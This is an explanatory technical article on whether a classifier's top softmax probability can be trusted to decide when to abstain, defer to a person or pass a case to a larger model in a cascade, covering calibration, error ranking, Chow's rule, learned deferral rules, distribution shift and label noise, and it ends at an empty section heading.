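# Can a classifier's top predicted probability be trusted for routing under distribution shift and label noise?

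## The top predicted probability and how it is used to route cases

A neural classifier is a network that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might identify the digit in a scanned box, the disease in an X-ray or the topic of a support ticket. It also outputs a probability for every class, and engineers widely treat the largest of these, the top probability, as a measure of how far to trust the answer. The system accepts the answer if the top probability is above a cut-off, and otherwise abstains or passes the case to a larger model or a person. Making this decision for each input is called routing. It needs no extra computation to get the top probability, because the network already produces it. However, engineers choose and check the cut-off on one set of labelled data and then apply it to other data. The inputs may have changed between the two (distribution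 shift), and some of the labels may have been wrong from the start (label noise).

### From raw outputs to a top probability

For a list of $K$ classes, the last layer of the network produces $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, known as logits, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. In the notation of Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*,

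$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

The results are positive and sum to 1. The network's answer is the class with the largest $\pi_k$, and the top probability is $\max_k \pi_k$, also called maximum softmax probability or softmax response. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the top probability is 0.844.

This calculation does not guarantee that a classifier with a top probability of 0.844 is right 84.4% of the time. Raising the leading logit from 3 to 5 increases the top probability to 0.976. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many overconfident answers to this fast growth of the exponential.

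Training pulls a network's outputs towards the true class frequencies, up to a point. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label, and its expected value is lowest when the outputs equal the true class probabilities. But a large network can classify nearly all its training examples correctly, and it can then keep lowering the training loss just by raising its confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same test data rose.

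Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the top probability in the example drops from 0.844 to 0.629 and the predicted class stays the same. Engineers fit $T$ by minimising cross-entropy on fresh labelled examples, called the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits is guaranteed to leave every predicted class unchanged. They also point out that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every top probability to 1.

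### Abstaining, deferring and cascading

Write $s(x)$ for the top probability on input $x$ and $t$ for the threshold. In selective prediction the classifier answers when $s(x) \ge t$ and otherwise abstains. Two numbers describe the outcome:

$$\text{coverage} = P(s(X) \ge t), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(\hat{Y} \ne Y \mid s(X) \ge t),$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's answer and $Y$ the correct one. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier handles itself, and selective risk is its error rate on that share. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually, though not always, lowers selective risk as well.

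In deferral, someone else answers the cases the classifier does not. *Soft Dice Confidence* (Borges, Pacheco and Silva, 2024) describes this arrangement for medical imaging software that outlines an organ or a lesion. High-confidence outlines go through with little inspection and a specialist redoes the others, so higher coverage directly reduces the work left for people. *Learning with Rejection* gives the everyday example of a telephone system that transfers a caller to a customer representative.

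Selective risk alone is not enough to evaluate a deferral system, because the specialist makes mistakes too. Suppose the classifier keeps 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 840 of them right. If the specialist gets 90 of the other 100 right, the total is 930 correct. If those 100 cases are also hard for people and the specialist gets only 60 right, the total is 900. The best deferral rule therefore depends on the errors of both the classifier and the specialist.

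A cascade is a chain of models ordered by how much compute they use. The smallest model answers first, and if its top probability is low, the case goes to the next model. Suppose the large model uses ten times as much compute per case as the small one. If the small model answers 90% of cases itself (90% coverage), a two-model cascade uses an average of 2 units per case (1 for the small model, plus a tenth of 10), compared with 10 for running the large model on everything. At 60% coverage, the average is 5. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on abstention, describes a training loss called Gatekeeper that tunes the small model to be confident on easy tasks and pass harder ones on.

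### From Chow's reject option to softmax response

The reject option is much older than deep learning. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, where worn type and noisy equipment corrupt the input. Chow posed the problem in two ways, as minimising the expected loss from the system's decisions or as minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived a general relation between the error and rejection rates. The solution, now known as Chow's rule and restated in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), is to reject an input when its largest class probability falls below a threshold.

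Chow's rule uses the true class probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Practitioners use the network's estimates instead, and Borges and colleagues show that this gives exactly the threshold rule on the top probability. The proof that Chow's rule is optimal does not hold for these estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

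Engineers were thresholding network outputs long before today's terminology was standard. Garris and Wilson, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built a reader for hand-printed text and compared two ways of rejecting doubtful characters in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*. One applied a threshold to the activation of the winning output unit. The other used a second network, trained on all the outputs of the first, to accept or reject each answer.

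Hendrycks and Gimpel made the top probability the standard baseline for deep networks, with tests on images, text and speech. A year later, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used it to build selective classifiers. Their procedure picks a threshold that keeps the error rate under a chosen target with high probability. They compared the top probability with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, at 60% coverage, 10% of the answers kept using the top probability were wrong, compared with more than 20% using dropout. They argued that the score need not be a correct probability as long as it puts the answers in the right order.

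### Calibration, error ranking and a threshold that holds

Geifman and El-Yaniv's argument separates two properties that everyday talk of "confidence" runs together, and routing in practice needs a third.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and frequency. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made at 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, $P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid s(X) = p) = p$ for every $p$. To measure the departure from this on $n$ test cases, researchers sort the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

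$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average top probability. Zero is perfect. Within a bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel, so a low ECE is weaker evidence than it looks.

Error ranking is how well the score places wrong answers below right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it depends only on the order of the scores.

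The remaining property is whether a threshold fixed in advance keeps its original coverage and selective risk on new data. Engineers can check this without a summary index by measuring both quantities at that threshold when they choose it and again on the new data.

Neither calibration nor good ranking guarantees the other. Suppose a classifier outputs a top probability of 0.8 for every input and is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, and it is useless for routing because any threshold keeps either every case or none. Now suppose a score equals 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one, again with 80% right. (This score can't be a top probability, which is never below $1/K$.) It is perfectly calibrated and ranks perfectly. Halving every score leaves the ranking perfect but raises ECE from 0 to 0.4, because the answers scored 0.5 are always right. Routing stays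 the same if the threshold is also halved, but coverage drops to zero if the threshold stays at 0.7.

A threshold can also fail while the probabilities stay correct. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 on easy inputs and is right 90% of the time, and outputs 0.6 on hard ones and is right 60% of the time. It keeps answers above 0.8 and sends the rest to human review. If the share of easy inputs falls from 70% in testing to 40% after launch, calibration is still perfect, AUROC barely moves (from 0.70 to 0.68), and selective risk stays at 10%, but the share of cases sent to review doubles from 30% to 60%. In a different failure, the mix stays the same but answers given at 0.9 are now right only 75% of the time. Coverage is unchanged, so a dashboard that tracks only the referral rate would miss the rise in selective risk from 10% to 25%.

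In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the top probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%. The wrong answers had an average top probability of 80%, which Hendrycks and Gimpel take as a sign that the number is misleading as a direct measure of confidence. That average does not by itself prove miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated classifier could produce it too. A classifier that outputs 1.0 on three-quarters of its inputs and is always right there, and outputs 0.8 on the rest and is right four times in five, also has a 5% error rate and an average top probability of 0.80 on its errors. The paper has better evidence from a network trained on handwritten digits, which gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Guo and colleagues tested calibration directly on ordinary inputs by comparing confidence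 with accuracy bin by bin. On CIFAR-100, a small network from an older generation was close to calibrated, while a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy.

### The risk-coverage curve and the oracle ceiling

The risk-coverage curve shows how many errors remain at a given workload, which AUROC does not. Researchers draw it by gradually lowering the threshold and plotting selective risk against coverage. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot one for a CIFAR-100 network with the top probability as the score. The error rate is about 0.29 at full coverage and falls to about 0.06 when the less confident half of the cases is dropped.

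The area under this curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) calls it the foremost metric for selective classifiers. Its weakness is that it depends on accuracy as well as on how well the score ranks predictions, so a more accurate classifier gets a lower AURC even with a useless score. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv therefore subtract the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would give. With error rate $r$, that area is approximately $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, or 0.048 for their network. The remainder, called the excess AURC, is zero when every wrong answer scores below every right one.

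The perfect ranking also sets a limit at each single coverage level. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write this oracle ceiling for a classifier with overall accuracy $a$ at coverage $c$ as

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a, \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a. \end{cases}$$

If a classifier is right on 840 of 1,000 cases and abstains on 100, its accuracy on the rest is highest when all 100 abstentions are on wrong answers. That leaves 840 right out of 900, or 93.3%. No confidence score can raise accuracy above this limit at the same coverage without changing the answers themselves. A real system that reached 89% at the same coverage would have 801 right answers among its 900, which means that it abstained on 61 wrong answers and 39 right ones. To reach 95% accuracy, this classifier must abstain on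 at least 11.6% of cases, and to reach 100%, on at least 16%.

The gap between the ceiling and the actual accuracy, averaged over all coverage levels, is the excess AURC. The ceiling may be higher than any score can reach, because it assumes that every error can in principle be recognised in advance. When the input does not determine the answer, no score can predict which of two equally doubtful cases will be wrong.

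On these measures, real networks can do well at calibration without doing equally well at ranking, or the reverse. Rabanser's thesis reports the following CIFAR-100 results for the plain top probability, a temperature-scaled version, and a deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five separately trained networks.

| Network | ECE: plain | ECE: scaled | ECE: ensemble | Excess AURC: plain | Excess AURC: scaled | Excess AURC: ensemble |
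|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removes almost all of the calibration error but almost none of the excess AURC. The ensemble there is less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled network but routes cases much better. Its predictions also differ from a single network's, so some of that gain may come from accuracy rather than ordering. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that temperature scaling made calibration worse on a network that was already close to calibrated, raising ECE from 0.035 to 0.043 while AUROC stayed at 0.722.

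With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by top probability, as Rabanser and Papernot point out, although some papers say it cannot. With two classes the ranking is fixed, because the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. Suppose there are ten classes. On input A the leading logit is 1 above a single rival, and the other eight are too low to matter. On input B it is 3 above all nine others. At $T = 1$ the top probability is higher for A (0.73 against 0.69), but at $T = 0.5$ it is higher for B (0.98 against 0.88). The effect is usually small. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), which covers 523 ImageNet classifiers, reports that the models whose AUROC improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, and that AUROC often improved without ECE improving, or the reverse.

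### Kinds of shift and kinds of label noise

All these measurements assume that the test data resemble the cases the system will handle and that the test labels are correct. Both assumptions can fail in several ways, with different effects on the top probability.

A hospital's X-ray classifier can illustrate three kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the relation between input and correct label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. This happens if the hospital buys a new scanner that produces darker images. Rabanser and Papernot test covariate shift on photographs with artificial corruptions and on cancer slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. In label shift, the class frequencies, $P(Y)$, change while each class looks the same as before, $P(X \mid Y)$. For example, a flu season might triple the share of pneumonia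 cases. In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, as when a medical board revises the criteria for a diagnosis and an image that used to count as healthy no longer does. A fixed classifier still outputs the same top probability for that image, so the probability can't be used to detect the change.

Inputs from unseen classes are a separate problem, because the softmax distributes a total probability of 1 among the listed diseases even when the correct one is missing. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to more than one class, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Chow's rule addresses ambiguity, and early tests of whether the top probability also detects novel inputs gave mixed results. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave typeface characters to their handwritten-digit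 network, the average top probability was 92%, and the AUROC for separating the characters from real digits was 85%. Scene photographs given to the CIFAR-10 network were easier to separate, with an average top probability of 72% and an AUROC of 95%.

Label noise also comes in several forms. Under uniform noise, every label is equally likely to be wrong, and every wrong class is equally likely to replace the right one. Under class-dependent noise, the chance of each wrong label depends on the true class. Annotators label a husky "wolf" far more often than "lorry", for example. Under input-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake varies from one example to the next, so a blurred husky is mislabelled more often than a sharp one. This form matters most for routing, because human mistakes then cluster on the same inputs that are difficult for the classifier. Some papers, including Rabanser and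 Papernot's, also use "label noise" for inputs whose correct label is inherently unpredictable. This is a different condition, because a classifier should give an ambiguous image a low top probability, whereas an annotator's mistake on a clear image is no reason for a low one.

The effect of wrong labels depends on which dataset contains them. In the training set, they affect the network's answers and probabilities. In the calibration set, they distort the temperature or threshold that engineers fit there, but don't change the network. If 5% of calibration labels are wrong at random, even a nearly flawless classifier will appear to have an error rate of about 5% at every threshold, so no threshold will meet a 2% target. In the test set, wrong labels affect only the evaluation, but can distort it badly. If 5% of test labels are wrong at random, a classifier that makes no mistakes will have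 a measured accuracy of 95%. Its apparent errors will be spread randomly across its scores, so its measured AUROC will be near 0.5, the value for random guessing.

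## The routing rule an ideal system would follow

Chow's rule follows from comparing two costs on each input. Charge 1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a right one and $c$ for abstaining, where $c$ lies between 0 and 1. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the true probability that class $k$ is the correct one for input $x$. Answering with class $k$ has an expected cost of $1 - \eta_k(x)$, which is lowest for the most probable class, and abstaining costs $c$. The best policy is therefore to abstain when

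$$\max_k \eta_k(x) \le 1 - c$$

and otherwise to answer with the most probable class. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form and lets $c$ vary from one input to the next. If an abstention costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8.

The rule tolerates considerable miscalibration because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point with $c = 0.2$, where any true probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A network that outputs 0.99 when the true probability is 0.88 therefore makes the same decision as a calibrated one. Miscalibration does harm when the network outputs 0.85 and the true probability is 0.75, because it then answers a case that it should have passed on.

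Chow's rule takes no account of who answers a rejected case, so it needs extending for deferral, where the second decision-maker's errors count too.

### The optimal rule for two models

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, work out the best possible rule for a cascade of two fixed classifiers, $h_1$ and the more expensive $h_2$. Let $r(x) = 1$ if the system sends input $x$ to the second model and $r(x) = 0$ if it keeps the first model's answer. Now let $c$ be the cost of calling the second model, measured in errors: at $c = 0.05$, twenty calls cost as much as one mistake. The quantity to minimise is

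$$P(Y \ne h_1(X),\, r(X) = 0) + P(Y \ne h_2(X),\, r(X) = 1) + c\,P(r(X) = 1).$$

Write $q_1(x)$ and $q_2(x)$ for the chances that the first and second models are right on $x$. Keeping the input has an expected cost of $1 - q_1(x)$, and deferring it costs $1 - q_2(x) + c$. The system can decide separately for each input, so it minimises the total by taking the cheaper option every time. It should defer when

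$$q_2(x) - q_1(x) > c.$$

Many operators set a budget, such as "send at most 10% of cases to the large model", instead of a deferral cost $c$. The same rule covers them because, under mild assumptions, every budget corresponds to some value of $c$. The ideal system sorts the inputs by $q_2 - q_1$, the expected gain from deferring, and defers those with the largest gain first until the budget runs out or the gain reaches zero. A wrong routing decision increases the expected loss by $|q_2(x) - q_1(x) - c|$, so it matters little when the two models are about equally good and much more when one is far better. With more than two models, the ideal choice is the model with the lowest sum of error probability and cost.

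Chow's rule is the special case in which the second model is always right. With $q_2 = 1$, an input goes to the second model when $q_1(x) < 1 - c$, which is a threshold on the first model's chance of being right. If the second model makes mistakes but is equally accurate on every input, the rule is still a threshold on $q_1$. With $c = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.90 if the second model is right 95% of the time and 0.65 if it is right 70% of the time.

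### When the first model's confidence is enough

A confidence threshold uses $q_1$, or an estimate of it, and ignores $q_2$. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that ignoring $q_2$ makes no difference if $q_1$ and $q_1 - q_2$ put all inputs in the same order. The second model then helps most on the inputs that the first model is least likely to get right, so the threshold and the ideal rule defer the same inputs at every budget. This condition holds if the second model has the same error rate on every input, because subtracting a constant from $q_1$ does not change the order.

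Constant accuracy in the second model is sufficient, but not necessary, for ranking inputs by the first model's chance of being wrong to match ranking them by the gain from deferring. Suppose the first model is more likely to be right on one input than on another. The two rankings still agree if the second model's chance of being right on that input is also higher but by a smaller amount, or is the same or lower. For example, the first and second models might be right with probability 0.95 and 0.98 on a clear photograph, and 0.50 and 0.80 on a blurred one. The first model loses more accuracy on the blurred photograph, so the gain from deferring grows from 0.03 to 0.30. A large general-purpose model often loses less accuracy on harder inputs than a small one does, which helps explain why confidence thresholds have done well in so many cascades.

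The theorem is about the true chance $q_1$, but a real system has only the top probability. Routing can therefore go wrong in two separate ways. The top probability may rank inputs differently from $q_1$, and $q_1$ may rank them differently from the gain. Better calibration or error ranking helps only with the first problem.

### A perfect error detector can still route badly

In the following example, the top probability equals the first model's chance of being right, and the system can defer only one of three inputs.

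| Input | First model's chance of being right | Second model's chance of being right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Without deferral, the expected number of right answers is 1.05. A confidence threshold sends C to the second model, because C has the lowest score, and the expected number stays at 1.05. The ideal rule sends A instead, which raises the expected number to 1.45. The first model's confidence is correctly lowest on C, the input that model is most likely to get wrong, but the second model is just as likely to get C wrong.

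A confidence score that separates errors from right answers perfectly can still route cases poorly. Suppose the first model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the score ranks all 200 errors below all the right answers, so its AUROC is 1. The second model would correct 100 of those errors and repeat the other 100. If the budget allows 100 deferrals, the system could correct anywhere from none to all of the 100 correctable errors, depending on how the score orders the errors among themselves, so final accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. AUROC would be 1 in every case because it only compares errors with right answers.

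Jitkrittum and colleagues looked for this mismatch in real networks. They grouped ImageNet photographs by the first model's uncertainty (1 minus its top probability) and measured how often the first model was wrong and the second right. Where confidence thresholds routed badly, the uncertainty was systematically higher than this rate. Much of the uncertainty came from inputs that the second model also misclassified.

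### Specialists, label noise and shift

The paper identifies three situations in which the order of $q_1$ and the order of the gain are likely to differ.

The simplest case is a second model that is excellent on some inputs and close to guessing on the rest, such as one trained mostly on dog photographs. If the first model is unsure about a photograph of a ship, a confidence threshold will send it to the second model, which is even less likely to identify the ship. The system would do better to use its limited referrals on dog photographs, including some about which the first model is moderately confident.

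Label noise wastes deferrals in a similar way. Suppose some inputs have random labels drawn uniformly from $L$ classes. Any model's chance of matching such a label is $1/L$, so deferring gains nothing. The first model has low confidence on these inputs, so a confidence threshold defers them first. This argument holds only if neither model can predict the label better than the other, either because the label is unpredictable or because both models learned from the same corrupted data. If the cases go to a doctor who never saw the bad training labels, the first model's low confidence on a corrupted class is a good reason to defer.

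The remaining situation is distribution shift, where a top probability that suited the training data no longer suits the new data. Jitkrittum and colleagues focus on label shift. If a training set has 500 images of a common class and 50 of a rare one, a well-trained network shown an image that fits both equally well will give the common class ten times the probability, or 0.91 against 0.09 if no other class fits. In a test set with equal numbers of each, both probabilities should be 0.5. The shift can also directly change the gain from using a larger network, because that network may have learned the rare classes much better than the small one.

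### Learning when to defer

The ideal rule needs $q_2(x)$, but calling the second model to find out how well it would do defeats the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead train a small extra network, $g$, to predict the benefit of deferral from the first model's output alone. They leave both classifiers unchanged, run them on a held-out labelled set, record how each one did, and train $g$ on one of three targets. In the table, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' output probabilities, and $y$ is the recorded label.

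| Name | What $g$ learns to predict | Defer when |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, 0 otherwise | $g(x) > c$ |
| Diff-Prob | $p_2(y) - p_1(y)$, the difference in the probabilities given to the recorded label | $g(x) > c$ |
| MaxProb | The second model's top probability | $g(x)$ exceeds the first model's top probability by more than $c$ |

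Diff-01 is most closely linked to the ideal rule, because the average value of its target at input $x$ is exactly $q_2(x) - q_1(x)$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training with squared error would recover the ideal score. The paper also shows that when the learned score $g$ is imperfect, the risk exceeds the optimum by at most twice the root-mean-square error of $g$. This bound is loose in practice, since a root-mean-square error of 0.05 allows an excess risk of up to 0.10, which is larger than most differences between routing rules in the experiments.

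The extra network has only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. Its inputs are the entropy of the first model's probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are), the ten largest probabilities and the identity of the predicted class. The researchers trained it in a few minutes on held-out images, using 5,000 for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet. With these inputs, it can learn patterns that a single threshold cannot express. For example, it can defer predictions of "terrier" but keep predictions of "ship" at the same confidence, or defer inputs of middling confidence but keep those with high or low confidence.

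Learned rules also need correct labels, although uniform label noise does them limited harm. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the held-out labels is wrong and every wrong class is equally likely. The average Diff-01 target then shrinks by the factor $1 - \varepsilon K/(K-1)$ on every input, where $K$ is the number of classes. With 100 classes and 20% wrong labels, the factor is 0.80. The ideal ranking of inputs stays the same, so a fixed deferral budget still selects the right ones, but a fixed cost threshold must be rescaled by the same factor. If the wrong labels are concentrated in a few classes, the target shrinks more for those classes, and $g$ will underestimate the benefit of deferring inputs from them.

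### Tests of confidence thresholds against learned rules

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested how much it could help to use information about the second model, beginning with a rule that defers to it when its top probability is sufficiently above the first model's. The first model was MobileNet V2, a small network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The second was EfficientNet B0, a larger network trained on every image from the 119 dog classes plus a varying share of the other images. Using the second model's confidence added little when it was trained on all the other images, but brought significant gains when it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them.

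A specialist's top probability can also mislead. When trained only on dogs, EfficientNet B0 often gave high top probabilities for photographs of other things. A rule that compares the two models' top probabilities may then send those photographs to a model that has no correct class for them. This is a reason to train $g$ on whether the second model was right, or on the probability it gave to the recorded label, instead of on its top probability.

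The main tests compared confidence thresholds with the learned rules, which do not call the second model before deciding. There were three series:

- In the dog-specialist test, the researchers used the same two ImageNet networks and again reduced the share of non-dog images in the second model's training set.
- In the label-noise test, they gave random labels to the training images of 0, 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Both models, ResNet-8 and ResNet-14, learned from these labels.
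- In the shift test, they trained ResNet-8 and ResNet-56 on versions of CIFAR-100 in which 100, 50 or 25 classes had 500 images each and the others had 50. The test set contained all classes equally.

The paper plots accuracy against deferral rate. The table gives the approximate range of accuracies on each plot's scale. Each range covers all the rules, including random deferral, and all deferral rates, from using only the first model to using only the second.

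| Test | Uncorrupted | Intermediate | Most corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog specialist (share of non-dog images) | 65–75% (all) | 62–64% (4%) | 58–62% (2%) |
| Label noise (classes with random labels) | 60–66% (0) | 52–58% (10) | 44–48% (25) |
| Shift (classes with 500 images) | 60–70% (100) | 45–55% (50) | 38–48% (25) |

With a general-purpose second model on ordinary ImageNet, confidence was highly competitive. The learned rules did better when the second model was a specialist, especially at low deferral rates, but the differences were small. With 4% of the non-dog images, the best and worst rules were a few percentage points apart, and a learned rule's advantage over confidence was only part of that gap.

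In the label-noise test, the learned rules were more accurate than a confidence threshold over a wide range of deferral rates. With 25 corrupted classes, a quarter of a balanced test set belongs to classes that neither network could learn. A confidence threshold tends to defer those images first, so it can use up many of the allowed deferrals before reaching any image that the second model could classify correctly. The learned rules instead kept inputs with extremely low confidence at the first model and deferred others. The top probability was still useful for routing here, but the lowest values did not always warrant deferral.

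In the shift test, the learned rules gained little or nothing when all classes had 500 images. Diff-01 gained more as the imbalance grew. ResNet-56 performed better on the rare classes than ResNet-8 did, and Diff-01 learned to defer inputs from those classes.

Random labels on whole classes are an artificial kind of noise, so the researchers also tested Mini-ImageNet, a smaller photograph collection, with real-world label noise at a rate of 60%. They used two ResNet-10 networks of different widths, and Diff-01 again did significantly better than a confidence threshold. It also beat the threshold in a cascade of three networks (ResNet-8, ResNet-14 and ResNet-32) trained on CIFAR-100 with 25 corrupted classes.

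### Where learned rules gain nothing or overfit

A learned rule does not improve on confidence thresholding when the second model is almost always right. In its appendix, *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* pairs a deliberately weak first network, which has just two hidden units, with a ResNet-56 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The ResNet was highly accurate throughout, and thresholding the weak network's confidence was competitive with every learned rule.

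MaxProb also has little to learn if the second model outputs the true class probabilities. Predicting the second model's top probability from the first model's output then means estimating the true class probabilities again, which the first model was already trained to do. A small extra network is unlikely to do that better without new information.

The second model's mistakes may also be unpredictable from the first model's output. In that case, $g$ can at best predict the same average for every input. MaxProb then compares the first model's top probability with a constant, which is a confidence threshold again, so the labelled data and training time the rule used bring no improvement.

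Overfitting is worse, because it can make routing less accurate than the simple threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave the dog specialist 8% of the non-dog images, which made its advantage over the first model harder to predict. Diff-01 did well on the held-out images used to train it but not on the test images, even though its network was small. The accuracy scales of the two plots extend to about 70% for the training images and 66% for the test images. Each Diff-01 target is 1, 0 or −1, which is a very noisy measurement of a gain that might be 0.05, so Diff-01 can easily fit chance patterns even with 10,000 targets.

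### Later work on learned deferral

More recent papers keep the ideal rule but change how systems estimate it. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) uses features from both models to train a deferral model to recognise "gains", cases where the small model is wrong and the large one is right. This target does not count the cases where deferral replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose that, in some class, the large model corrects 20% of the answers and replaces right answers with wrong ones in another 20%. The gain target averages 0.2, which favours deferral, while Diff-01 averages 0, which does not. The two targets are nearly the same when the large model rarely gets wrong what the small model got right, so the choice between them matters most for specialists.

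*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) applies a new training loss to the same three kinds of corruption. Its scorer learns to tell apart two reweighted versions of the data, one emphasising examples the first model does well on and the other emphasising examples the second does well on. In the simplest form of the method, with a tuning parameter set to 0.5, an example has weight 1 in a model's version if that model gets it right and 0.14 if it gets it wrong. Examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, have equal weight in the two versions and so give no reason to prefer either model.

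The researchers compared this method with confidence thresholds and earlier learned rules on CIFAR-100 and two sets of medical images. On clean data, these methods performed about equally well. When ResNet-8 deferred a quarter of the CIFAR-100 test images to ResNet-32, accuracy was 65.1% with the confidence threshold, 65.3% with Diff-01, 65.2% with one version of the new method and 62.5% with random deferral. When it deferred half, the accuracies were 68.2%, 67.9%, 68.2% and 64.3%, respectively.

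On corrupted data, the new method was usually the best or second best. On skin-lesion images, confidence thresholds did extremely badly when the second model was a specialist. The results also weaken the case for Diff-01 as a general remedy. It was the strongest method on long-tailed CIFAR-100, but on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, it barely beat random deferral when the second model was a tumour specialist. At a 50% deferral rate, Diff-01 reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for random deferral and about 87% for MaxProb and the better version of the new method. The other version of the new method also lost accuracy in this test and varied more between runs.

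These experiments tested the learned rules under favourable conditions. Soen and colleagues corrupted the data used to train the classifiers but kept the held-out data for the deferral rule clean and similar to the test data. They warn that performance could drop noticeably if the data shift after the rule has been trained. Their results support retraining a deferral rule on clean labels from the new distribution, but don't show that a rule learned beforehand will still work after a shift from which no data have been sampled.

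An expert's accuracy can change even when the inputs and labels do not. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If there is no added penalty for using the expert's time, the ideal rule at time $t$ is to defer when the expert's current chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's. A case on which the classifier has a 0.8 chance should go to a fresh expert with a 0.9 chance, but stay with the classifier when fatigue has lowered the expert's chance to 0.7, even though the classifier's confidence is the same and equally accurate both times.

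Mou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators over 50 steps. Their baseline was a learned deferral rule that ignored time. A version with a separate deferral output for each step raised the combined system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.8% for the annotator with the largest improvement, and from 93.9% to 94.9% for the one with the smallest. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did about as well. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the recurrent network had similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although with only 200 answers the smallest gain could not be distinguished from zero.

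Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. When the expert followed the pattern seen in training, withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered the recurrent network's performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern, making a difference of up to 0.58 points in one test with a temporary drop in the expert's accuracy. But the system gets feedback on the expert only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot detect when the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional case to check.

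## What theory predicts when inputs shift or labels are wrong

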